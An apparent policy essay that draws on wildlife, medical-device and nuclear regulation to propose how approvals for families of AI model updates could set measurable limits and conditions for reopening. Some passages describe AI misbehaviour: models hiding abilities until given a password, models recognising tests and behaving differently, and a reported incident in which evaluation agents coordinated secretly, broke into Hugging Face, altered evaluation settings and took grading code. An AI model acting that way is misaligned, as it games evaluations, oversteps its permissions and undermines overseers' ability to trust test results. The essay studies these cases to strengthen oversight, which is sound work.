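The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia left the part with step-down review in place because the environmental groups had not challenged it. The court did not rule that this part was lawful, so its survival gives step-down review less support than it might seem to. The judge could remove the other part because this one did not depend on it, which suggests a practical reason to keep different kinds of coverage separate when drafting an approval.

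### The case for leaving the analysis until later

Judge Henderson argued in her dissent in the Florida case that nobody in 2020 could have known which permits Florida would issue over the life of its programme, so a detailed forecast of their effects would have been largely guesswork. She thought it reasonable for the FWS to rely on a process for examining each permit when the facts were available.

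The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had accepted similar reasoning in *Cooling Water Intake Structure Coalition v. EPA* (2018), and Florida modelled its plan on that case. The case concerned an EPA rule on structures that draw in cooling water for power stations and other plants, which kill aquatic animals. States would apply the rule through permits, with technical assistance from the wildlife agencies. The court held that those agencies did not have to assess every future permit at the outset, and that their lack of information justified leaving out a take limit. It also treated the later process as mandatory, because the agencies had made their favourable opinion conditional on it.

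Judge Wilkins examined the authorities that the Second Circuit had cited. As he read them, they allow an agency to use a measurable surrogate, such as an area of habitat, when it can't practically count the animals, but none allows an agency to set no limit. The D.C. Circuit was not bound by the Second Circuit's decision and disagreed with it.

According to the Florida Specifier's *Federal Government Seeks Review in Florida Section 404 Case* (2026), the government now argues that having to predict the impact of every future permit would make it hard for any state to take over a programme. The appeals court had offered the alternative of leaving the estimate to later Section 7 consultations, but the government says these would never be required because a state permit is not a federal action. Whoever grants a family approval for AI models could avoid this problem by making later reviews a condition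 of the approval.

Henderson is more persuasive on grouping. The FWS had assessed Florida's wildlife in "guilds", groups of species with similar traits and habitats, but the trial court had wanted an analysis of each species. Henderson thought groups were acceptable where a programme would affect all their members in much the same way. She discussed a 2010 case from Montana in which the FWS had sorted 387 species by risk. In her reading, the agency lost because its method did not account for differences in the species' critical habitats, rather than because it had grouped them.

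An approval for a family of AI models may need different boundaries for different threats. For example, two checkpoints might belong together in an analysis of biological misuse because all their output passes through the same filter, but not in an analysis of sabotage if the developer trained them by different methods.

### Approving changes in advance

American rules for medical devices come closer to approving future software outright. A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. In its December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes in the plan, provide a protocol for developing,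 testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

For example, the plan for software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from more brands of X-ray machine. The protocol would specify which images to keep aside for testing and what share of collapsed lungs the new version must catch. If the new version fell short, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. The manufacturer would need a new submission to make the software look for tumours as well, because the FDA had not reviewed it for that use.

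The FDA approves the test and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. This is reasonable when the changes are specific and doctors can establish the right answers. It is harder to justify for a general-purpose model, because training meant to improve its programming skills might also improve its knowledge of viruses, which a test of programming alone would miss.

A manufacturer can win clearance for a new device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the maker of the existing device has changed it under a plan, Congress also requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes. A family approval could adopt the same safeguard by keeping its reference model fixed.

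The nuclear change rule, 10 CFR 50.59, sorts changes by their effect on the plant's safety analysis instead of listing approved changes. Under the version that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1999, an operator may change a plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the change doesn't alter the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Several criteria cover changes that would more than minimally increase the likelihood or consequences of accidents and equipment failures already in the safety report. Others cover changes that could cause a new type of accident or that depart from the report's method of analysis.

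The operator applies the criteria itself, keeps records, and sends the commission a summary at least every two years. The rule is flexible because the same criteria apply to a new valve and a new computer. But it depends on a safety report that describes the important accidents well. Frontier AI developers don't yet have an equally mature analysis to compare their updates with, so a finding that an update creates no new type of accident would be much less reassuring.

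### Drawing the boundary for AI updates

An AI developer could define a family by the type of update, a ceiling on capability, the safeguards that must remain in place, or a period of time.

The type of change is the easiest criterion to apply, because the developer knows what it is changing before it runs any tests. But type can be misleading. In the earlier biology example, file downloads looked like a minor feature, but they let the model's output bypass the filter. OpenAI's framework also accounts for the possibility that a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The FDA's approach reduces this problem by attaching a test to each type of change. An approval that covers "further training by the reference model's method, with no new kinds of data, if biology scores stay within the declared range" would be much better than one that covers "minor training updates", because a reviewer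 could check whether an update qualifies.

A capability ceiling suits a safety case based on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe. As long as the model stays below the ceiling, it matters less how the developer changed it. However, someone has to test each new checkpoint to find out whether it is below the ceiling. Buhl and colleagues' buffer for further training partly avoids this problem by limiting the computation used, which a developer can know beforehand. But better training methods can produce a larger gain in capability from the same computation.

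If the safety case rests on control, the approval can specify the safeguards. For the biology assistant, it might require that every output pass through the tested version of the filter. The developer could then change the model fairly freely, but a more capable model might find a way around a filter that worked on its predecessor, for instance by writing dangerous instructions in a code the filter doesn't recognise. So the approval probably also needs a capability ceiling, no higher than the level of ability the safeguards were tested against. If the case instead rests on the model being trustworthy, the approval should specify the training method.

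An expiry date is a useful backstop because it forces someone to review the safety case even if the developer has changed nothing. An expiry date alone is a bad way to define the family, because a developer can change a model a great deal in six months.

An update should have to satisfy all of these boundaries, because it would be risky to let a developer pick whichever ones the update satisfies.

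Some updates within the boundary should still get a short review before release, and the wildlife rules suggest how to choose them. If the original assessment examined the effects of a type of update and set a limit on them, the developer can go ahead without one. Rewording the biology assistant's system prompt might qualify, because testers can try many wordings in advance and the filter still checks every answer. A new checkpoint usually would not, because it did not exist to be tested during the original assessment. It should wait for a step-down review, as the rebuilding of a bridge does.

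A short review can reuse earlier work without accepting weaker evidence. Under Section 402.12(g) of the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency planning a project very similar to an earlier one may rely on the earlier biological assessment. The agency must certify in writing that the project would have similar impacts on the same species in the same area, that no new species or critical habitat is involved, and that it has added any relevant new information to the assessment. An AI developer could likewise certify that a checkpoint's training method and uses match those approved, that it knows of no new threat, and that it has added fresh test results. The review could follow Lee and colleagues' template for arguing that a system remains acceptably safe after an update.

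The Florida and coal cases also suggest that the reviewer should have to give an answer, so that silence never counts as consent, and should be able to stop the release. A review without those features may still produce helpful advice, but it can't replace analysis that the original approval left out.

Some changes should fall outside the family. Connecting the model to a payments system, adopting a new training method or opening the product to anonymous users could each undermine a part of the safety argument that a short review would assume still holds. The developer should amend the safety case before releasing an update with such a change.

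Reviewing every released checkpoint would take away some of the benefit of a family approval, and developers may object that it would take away most of it. But the reviewer could concentrate on what had changed since the reference model instead of rereading the whole case. Early approvals could resemble framework programmes, with only a few types of update approved outright. For each new checkpoint, the developer could record the test results it expected before running the tests. Several accurate predictions in a row for one type of update would give reviewers some evidence for approving that type outright, while wrong predictions would give them a reason to keep reviewing each update or to make the family smaller.

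## Setting a measurable limit

A reopening condition is more useful if it sets a measurable limit that the developer must accept before seeing any results, because a developer can stretch the meaning of a word like "significantly". Florida's take statement had no such limit, which is partly why the D.C. Circuit set it aside. Agencies have also written limits that looked usable but turned out not to be.

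### Limits that could not work

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a vague limit on harm to the loach minnow, a small fish, in *Arizona Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife* (2001). Cattle can crush the minnow's eggs, and grazing sends soil into the gaps between stones where it spawns. The Fish and Wildlife Service expected some harm on one grazing area of about 22,600 acres but thought it would be difficult to detect, so it set no numerical limit. Harm would exceed the limit if "ecological conditions" did not improve. The Service defined those conditions with a long list that included soil, vegetation and water temperature.

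The court did not object in principle to using habitat in place of a count, but the FWS had not explained how the items on its list were connected to minnow deaths. The ranchers, who had brought the suit, also couldn't tell whether they were complying, because the FWS alone would decide whether conditions had improved. A vague limit leaves the regulated party dependent on the regulator's discretion, so AI developers have their own reasons to want a precise one.

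The court said the limit should ideally be a specific number. Its examples from earlier cases were six red squirrels a year for building a telescope and fifty-two snakes during construction of a landfill.

Six years later, in *Oregon Natural Resources Council v. Allen* (2007), the same court considered about 75 timber sales, mostly in one Oregon river basin. The FWS had permitted the take of "all spotted owls" associated with logging 22,227 acres of suitable habitat. If the FWS had expected the loggers to harm 40 owls and they had harmed 100 by the halfway point, they would still have been within the limit. They could reach it only by finishing the project, when reopening the consultation would no longer help the owls.

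The FWS replied that a take statement exists only to lift the ban on harming protected animals and need not provide for reopening. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because it would make the rules on monitoring and reinitiation meaningless. The court also faulted the FWS for not explaining why it had no number. The FWS had said its owl surveys were out of date, but not that it could not do new ones. An AI developer would be making the same excuse if it said it could not measure a risk because it had not built the test.

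The FWS also made the mistake of leaving the take limit unchanged after it withdrew its approval for logging at least 5,383 acres of critical habitat. The limit then allowed more harm than the FWS had analysed for the logging it still approved. If a reviewer removes some updates from a family of AI models, the limits may need recalculating too.

A limit can also be too low to work. The court cited an earlier case in which an agency had set the limit at the taking of "any individual" marine animal. Nobody was likely to notice the loss of a single animal, so the limit would probably never have reopened anything. A limit of zero harmful answers across millions of conversations has the same weakness, unless the developer can reliably detect a single harmful answer.

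### Three tests for a surrogate

A surrogate is something measurable that stands in for a harm too hard to count directly. Since 2015, Section 402.14(i)(1)(i), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Consultation Procedures*, has allowed the wildlife agencies to use one if they:

- describe the causal link between the surrogate and harm to the species;
- explain why it is not practical to count individual animals or monitor the harm to them;
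- set a clear standard for determining when take has exceeded the expected level.

The causal link does not have to be exact. In the minnow case, the Ninth Circuit said that the FWS must show a link between the activity and the harm, but not a specific number of deaths.

On 18 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona applied these tests to grazing across most of the Coronado National Forest (*Center for Biological Diversity v. Moore*, 2026). Some Sonora chub, another small fish, live in 1.2 miles of stream open to cattle. For everyday grazing, the FWS had written that take would exceed the limit if the Forest Service missed its deadline for inspecting and repairing fences, or if cattle ate more than the authorised amount of forage in two out of three checks.

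Those measures came from the grazing programme, which used them to monitor its own goals rather than the condition of the fish. As the court pointed out, cattle could trample every chub in the 1.2 miles without anyone having to reopen the consultation, as long as the fences and forage stayed within the rules. An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it set a limit on how many safety tests it completed late, because it could complete every test on time and still have a dangerous model.

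The limit for the Chiricahua leopard frog was much better. It used features that the frog needs, such as suitable vegetation and water neither too salty nor too acidic. Take would exceed the limit if at least one body of water, or 10% of them if that was more, failed on any feature for two years running. But the court rejected this limit as well, because damage counted only if it was "directly attributable" to livestock, and the FWS had not specified who would decide that, by what measure, or how much causation was enough. A limit on AI incidents "caused by the update" would fail for the same reason.

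The court still upheld the finding that grazing would not jeopardise either species, so an approval can have a useless limit even when the safety analysis behind it is adequate.

### The turtle caps in Hawaii

Exceeding a take limit reopens the consultation but does not automatically stop the work. Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery has worked under a stricter kind of limit. Its boats sometimes hook or entangle leatherback and loggerhead turtles, and since 2004 the fleet has had yearly caps on these encounters. When the fleet reaches a cap, the National Marine Fisheries Service closes the fishery for the rest of the calendar year, without anyone having to decide whether the harm is significant.

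The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2025) says the caps were meant to keep harm within the levels analysed in the biological opinion while the government gathered information about new hooks and bait. A family approval would need limits for much the same reason.

The caps apply to encounters, which people on the boat can count the same day. A cap based on the turtle population would have been nearly useless. In *Pacific Island Fisheries; Sea Turtle Limits in the Hawaii Shallow-Set Longline Fishery* (2020), the National Marine Fisheries Service discusses a model in which the difference between leatherback numbers with and without the fishery is undetectable for roughly 40 years.

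By 2018 the caps were 34 loggerheads and 26 leatherbacks. The fishery closed that May after encountering 33 loggerheads, one short of the cap, as the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Closure of Swordfish fishery underscores Sea Turtle management success* (2018) reports. It closed because of a lawsuit. In *Pacific Island Fisheries Closure of the 2018 Hawaii Shallow Set Longline Fishery*, the National Marine Fisheries Service (2018) explains that the Ninth Circuit had overturned its finding that the fishery would not jeopardise loggerheads, and that the parties then agreed to the closure in a settlement. Staying under a limit gives little assurance of safety if the analysis behind the limit was wrong.

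Under a court order, the National Marine Fisheries Service then halved the loggerhead cap to 17 from the start of 2019 (*Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery; Court Order*, 2018). The fleet reached 17 in less than three months, and the agency closed the fishery from 27 March to 31 December (*Closure of the 2019 Hawaii Shallow-Set Pelagic Longline Fishery*, 2019). In late March, the agency released a draft biological opinion that proposed a loggerhead cap of 36, more than twice the cap the fleet had just reached (Environment Hawaii, *Longliners Chafe at Draft Measures to Protect Endangered Sea Turtles*).

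In September 2020 the agency removed the loggerhead cap, saying the species did not need it at that time, and cut the leatherback cap from 26 to 16. If the fleet exceeds the take limit for loggerheads, the agency now must reopen the consultation but need not close the fishery. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2020) kept the authority to bring the cap back. Civil Beat's *Sea turtles for swordfish feds may lift cap on endangered species* (2019) reported that an Earthjustice lawyer found the removal particularly concerning, although the loggerhead population was growing by about 2% a year, according to the biological opinion.

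The 2020 rule also added limits for each trip. A boat that encounters five loggerheads or two leatherbacks must stop fishing and return to port, while the rest of the fleet keeps fishing. An AI approval could likewise give each product its own small limit, so that one problematic product reaches its limit before the whole family does.

Automatic closure is expensive. The fishery brought in about $1.5 million in 2018, compared with about six times as much in 2009, when it operated all year. In SeafoodSource's *Hawaiian longline fishery for swordfish closed due to turtle interactions*, a fisherman says large buyers had worried about whether the supply was reliable, and blames the agency for taking so long over its new biological opinion.

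The council now wants the leatherback cap removed as well. In March, it still ranked revising the turtle limits a close second among its priorities (Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, 2026). One argument it gives is that the fleet has reached 16 leatherbacks only once in 20 years, but this is weak because a cap on a rare harm ought to be reached rarely. The cost of closures is a better argument. AI developers will probably press for looser limits too once a limit has blocked a release, so under the approval, any loosening should count as a change to the safety case and require new evidence.

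### What an AI developer could measure

A developer can easily explain why directly counting catastrophic harm is impractical, since it would mean waiting for deaths from, for example, an AI-assisted biological weapon before reopening the safety case. For ordinary harms, such as fraudulent payments by an agent, the developer can often count the harm itself and needs a surrogate less. The other two tests, the causal link and the clear standard, are harder to pass.

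Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities can set a clear limit. For example, the approval might require reassessment if a new checkpoint scores more than five points above the reference model on a named virology test, with the same tools and the same computing time per answer. The causal link to harm is looser, because answering questions about viruses is very different from making a weapon. Anthropic's quick biology tests left the level of risk unclear. A jump in the score is still a decent reason to reassess the risk.

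These tests also become too easy as models improve. If the reference model already scores 97%, no later model can score five points higher. Like "all spotted owls", the limit can then never be exceeded, so the developer needs a harder test.

The rate of harmful compliance, meaning the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, is a closer measure of actual misuse, but it depends heavily on who writes the requests and what counts as a harmful answer. A model that repeats an encyclopedia entry on anthrax has complied but has given little real help. The approval therefore has to fix both the requests and the grading rules. The requests should also be kept secret from the people who train the model, because they could otherwise teach it to refuse those requests and little else.

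If the safety case depends on a filter, the natural measure is how hard the filter is to defeat. In the biology example, skilled testers tried for 500 hours and failed. The limit might be that an equally skilled team, with the same access, must not find a reliable way through in 500 hours. The causal link is strong because a real attacker would have to do what the testers do. But a bored or inexperienced team will find fewer weaknesses, and a developer that wants to stay within the limit has a reason to hire one. The approval should therefore specify the testers' qualifications, and paying them a bonus for getting through would be sensible.

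Incident rates are the measure closest to real harm, but they depend on detection. A developer that improves its monitoring may report more incidents from a model that has not changed, and a careless developer may report none.

Whether the limit is a rate or a total also matters. The turtle caps are totals, so more fishing uses them up sooner. If an AI model causes one serious incident per million conversations, an increase from 10 million to 100 million conversations a day raises the daily total from 10 incidents to 100 without changing the rate. A family approval probably needs both kinds of limit, because a rate is better for detecting that an update has changed the model's behaviour and a total is better for limiting the harm.

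### How many trials a rare failure takes

Many of these limits would apply to failures that should be very rare, and a clean test result proves less about those than people tend to assume. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

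(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 500 clean trials, the bound is 0.6%, so the model might still fail as often as once in about 170 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

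A small test will usually miss a rare failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 trials has about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

Good models can also fail the large test by bad luck. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit requires, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, or roughly 1.6 in 10,000, which is above the limit.

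The developer can reduce these false alarms by running more trials and allowing a few failures. With 100,000 trials and up to four failures, the test still shows at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and the same good model now passes more than 99% of the time. But the developer has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks acceptable creates repeated chances to pass by luck.

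This arithmetic reveals a problem with Lee and colleagues' template, in which an updated model passes unless it scores worse than the old one by a statistically significant margin. Suppose the old model fails once in 1,000 trials and the new one fails five times. That difference is not statistically significant, so an update that may have made failures five times as common would pass. Smaller tests are even easier to pass. It would be safer to require the developer to show that the upper bound on the new model's failure rate is below a fixed limit, because a smaller test would then make passing harder. These figures are for one update, and the errors accumulate when a developer tests many in a row.

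The trials also have to be independent. If a developer takes 300 dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times, it has 30,000 prompts but perhaps little more information than 300 trials would give. Human testing is impractical at this scale, because 30,000 trials at an hour each would take one person about 15 years of full-time work.

Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to defeat the safeguards is usually a better measure than the failure rate on a fixed list of requests.

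### Weak tests, and models that recognise them

Extra trials reduce the uncertainty due to chance. They don't help if the test fails to bring out what the model can do, or if the model behaves differently because it is being tested.

Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Careful prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only further training recovered the ability from the models that hid it best. A developer that relied on prompting could have recorded a low score for a very capable model.

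A capability score shows the minimum a model can do, so the limit should be some way below the level that would be dangerous. The developer should put at least as much effort into testing each update as it put into testing the reference model. When a better elicitation method becomes available, the developer should use it to retest the reference model as well as the update. If both scores rise, the update did not cause the increase, and the original assessment underestimated the capabilities of the whole family.

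Models can also often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test made covert actions less common and unawareness made them more common.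 Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The same month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had examined an early version of the model. The model so often remarked that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

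Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In practice the situation is worse, because the developer does not know how many tests the model recognised.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and this affects some limits less than others. A separate filter that checks the model's output works the same way whether or not the model suspects a test, so figures on how easily the filter can be defeated are fairly robust. Figures on whether a model is trustworthy are affected most, because they depend on what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

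A family approval could include a condition on test results. If an updated model mentions more often than the reference model did that it is being tested, its clean results should not count as evidence that it is within the limit. The approval should also forbid the developer from getting around this condition by training the model not to mention tests, because that would hide its awareness of being tested without removing it.

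## Events that should reopen the approval

A measured limit detects only the harms that somebody thought to measure. An approval also needs conditions for reopening it after unexpected events, such as a surprising test result, a promised safeguard that is never put in place, or a danger that experts recognise only later. American wildlife law covers all of these in one short list.

### Four conditions

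Section 402.16(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires an agency to reopen a finished consultation in four situations:

1. the take exceeds the limit in the take statement;
2. new information reveals effects on a protected species or its critical habitat "in a manner or to an extent not previously considered";
3. someone modifies the action in a way that causes an effect the biological opinion did not consider;
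4. the government lists a new species, or designates new critical habitat, that the action may affect.

In the bridge programme, crews might kill more salmon than the limit allows. A survey might find salmon spawning in a stretch of river that everyone thought they only swam through. A contractor might start using explosives, or the government might list a rare mussel that lives under the bridges.

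Only the first condition involves a number. The second and third depend on what the original opinion considered, so they work only if the opinion records this properly. The rules require a detailed discussion of the action's effects, which gives people something to compare a new finding with. A safety case that reports only that testers looked for problems and found none would provide very little basis for that comparison.

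The four conditions have stayed in place through a lot of litigation. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, struck down a 2024 change to Section 402.16(a) that concerned who must ask for reinitiation and did not alter the four conditions. The online Code still displayed the 2024 wording on 17 August. The wildlife agencies expected to submit further final rules by 31 October, so the text may have changed since then. The Department of the Interior's *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty, Reduce Burdens* describes the proposal as a return to the 2019 framework. *Legal and Practical Implications of the Ninth Circuit's Cottonwood Environmental Law Center* (Ward, Sheikh and Hoover, 2022), a report for Congress, lists the same four conditions under that framework,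 so they will probably remain.

A regulator can also change a reopening condition without editing it, by changing how a term in it is defined. In July, the wildlife agencies issued a final rule removing their definition of "harm" (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026) that the agencies will no longer treat habitat damage alone as take once the rule takes effect, which is scheduled for 14 September. Logging that removes an owl's nesting trees but injures no owl might then not count toward the total. An AI developer could get the same result by narrowing its definition of an "incident", so the approval should fix such definitions along with the limits.

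### Whether an approved plan can be reopened

The four conditions apply only if the agency still has, or is legally allowed to have, discretionary involvement in the action or control over it. For example, they don't apply to an agency that has sold land outright, because it can no longer control what the buyer does.

This precondition is harder to apply to a plan. The Forest Service writes a plan for each national forest, setting out which uses suit which areas and what standards projects must meet. The plan usually doesn't authorise particular projects. Once the Forest Service has adopted it, one could say either that the agency has finished acting or that it acts under the plan every day.

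In *Pacific Rivers Council v. Thomas* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that the Forest Service had to consult again on its plans for two forests. After the Forest Service adopted the plans, the National Marine Fisheries Service had listed the chinook salmon, which lived in both forests, as threatened. The court considered the plans ongoing actions because every project in those forests had to follow them.

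The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Forest Guardians v. Forsgren* (2007). After the FWS listed a population of the Canada lynx as threatened, an environmental group wanted the Forest Service to consult on its existing plans for two forests. The court compared a forest plan to a regulation, because issuing a regulation is an action but applying it afterwards is not an ongoing one. Its reasoning was similar to that of a 2004 Supreme Court decision, under a different environmental statute, that approving a land-use plan completes the action. The group had not named any activity that the plans themselves authorised, so the court found no action that required consultation. According to Ward and colleagues, neither this decision nor *Pacific Rivers* addressed the text of the reinitiation rule.

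The Ninth Circuit addressed whether an agency must reopen a consultation after completing its action in *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2015). The Forest Service had amended the plans for 18 national forests to deal with the lynx, after a full consultation. Months later, the Fish and Wildlife Service designated more critical habitat, including areas in 11 of those forests. The Forest Service declined to reopen the consultation, arguing that its action was complete. The court ruled that the duty "does not terminate when the underlying action is complete" and lasts as long as the agency keeps discretionary involvement or control, which the Forest Service did because it was still running the forests under those plans.

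*Cottonwood* is the better guide for AI. A family approval resembles a forest plan because later updates rely on it, even though it may release nothing itself. If a developer could treat its safety case as finished on the day of approval, no later discovery could reopen it. The Tenth Circuit's position is more reasonable where every project gets its own full review, but a family approval is meant to avoid fully reviewing each update.

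The wildlife rule's precondition about control doesn't suit AI well, though, because it ends the duty to reopen when control is lost. A developer can strengthen the filter or withdraw the model while it runs on the developer's own servers, but can't recall copies once it has published the parameters for anyone to download. Applying the rule to AI would therefore reward developers for the less reversible choice. Publishing the parameters should instead fall outside the family and need its own assessment beforehand. A later discovery about the published model should still reopen the approval for related models on the developer's servers.

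### Broken limits and broken promises

The first condition is the easiest to copy, as long as the approval contains a limit. Ward and colleagues point out that forest plans generally have no take statement because they don't directly authorise specific actions. A family approval that left all its limits to step-down reviews would likewise contain no limit, so only the other three conditions could reopen it until those reviews set limits.

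The third condition, a modified action, partly overlaps with the existing amendment requirement. An update outside the approved description already needs an amendment to the safety case, just as a change to a forest plan usually requires a new consultation. *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1987) shows what the condition adds.

The Army Corps of Engineers was working on a highway and flood-control project in San Diego County that threatened the habitat of two endangered birds, the California least tern and the light-footed clapper rail. The Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) had concluded that the project would not jeopardise the birds, on the understanding that the Corps would acquire 188 acres of marsh to protect them. The Corps did not secure the land and refused the FWS's request to reopen the consultation. The Ninth Circuit held that the Corps had to reopen it. The plan still included the highway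 and the flood channel, but without the marsh it was no longer the project the FWS had approved.

Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose a safety case states that by March a team will be reading every conversation that the monitoring system flags, but by March the developer hasn't hired the team. A log of updates would show nothing unusual, because nobody has changed the model, its tools or its system prompt. The missing team should still count as a modification under the approval.

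It would be better still to give no credit for safeguards the developer has not committed to provide. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down a rule that let the wildlife agencies count proposed protections without evidence of "binding plans". The court relied on a 2008 case about dams, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to let "even a sincere general commitment to future improvements" offset harm to salmon that was certain to occur.

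The agencies had complained of a double standard because they assume that the harmful parts of a project will go ahead as proposed, but could not assume the same of the protective parts. The court said that precedent settled the matter. There is also a practical reason to treat the two differently, which is that an agency that wants a dam has a stronger incentive to finish the dam than to finish the fish ladder. Similarly, a developer has a stronger incentive to launch a product than to staff the team that monitors it.

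One part of the third condition, which applies when a modification causes an effect that the opinion did not consider, fits AI poorly. A biologist can often predict what explosives will do to fish, but developers often can't predict what further training will do to a model. Waiting for an effect to appear could mean reopening the case only after harm has occurred. For AI, any change that removes something the safety argument relies on should reopen the case, even if nobody has yet seen a bad result. The file-download feature would have met that condition on the day somebody proposed it.

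### New information: two examples from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

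This finding should reopen the approval of a family of agents if its safety case assumed that copies working in parallel could not coordinate, because the finding directly contradicts that assumption.

The biology assistant is a harder case. The break-in doesn't show whether its filter works, but it could undermine the evidence for the filter if that evidence came from automated tests on computers the agents had reached. Agents that can change evaluation settings can spoil test results, even for products that had no part in the attack. In that case, the developer would have to find out which results the agents could have affected before relying on them again.

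A competitor with its own family of agents should also check whether its safety case still holds. Section 402.16 doesn't restrict where new information comes from, so a study of salmon in one river could reopen a consultation about another river if it revealed an effect that nobody had considered. The European Code likewise counts incidents involving similar models. The competitor might find that its case still holds because its isolation is much stronger.

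The break-in also happened during testing, when no customer was using the agents, so a safety case limited to public use would not cover it. The activity under approval should therefore include the developer's testing and internal use, or this condition will miss some of the most informative events.

California has sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Under the wildlife rule, a developer could not deny that an event is new information just because it was foreseeable. The test is whether the earlier analysis considered the effect, so an effect that the assessors overlooked still counts.

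*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, unaided in every completed run. The network was hardened, with no deliberately planted way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra starting access.

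If a safety case argued that a family of models could not break into a well-defended company, this result should reopen it, despite the caveats. Testers might find that an alert security team would have stopped the attack, but the safety case would need that evidence and doesn't yet have it.

A case that relied on safeguards is in a better position, because the test did not show that an ordinary user could get the same help. But a person who gets past the safeguards now gains a much more powerful tool, perhaps for less than $200 per attack, so a failure rate that was tolerable for GPT-5.6 Sol may be too high for its successors. The wildlife rule would apply here because the words "to an extent" cover a known effect that turns out to be larger.

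The institute says its result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. If a safety case already assumed that level of ability, the result confirms the analysis and is no reason to reopen the approval. A dramatic headline is therefore a poor condition for reopening, because the same result can contradict one safety case and fit another.

### Threats that nobody had listed

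The fourth condition depends on an official list. When the government lists the mussel, it publishes a dated decision, so nobody can dispute whether the event has occurred. The nearest AI counterpart is a newly recognised threat, a way of causing serious harm that the original safety case left out because nobody yet took it seriously.

There is no official list of AI threats. Companies name risk categories in their safety frameworks, but a company can avoid adding one. An approval could name several bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, and require reopening if any of them formally finds a new threat. The approval should also be reopened if the developer adds a category to its own framework.

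Even then, the boundary would be less clear than in wildlife law, where the mussel is either on the list or not. The Hugging Face intrusion could meet the second condition, the fourth or both, because breaking into computers is an old threat, but hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organising a break-in together is arguably a new one.

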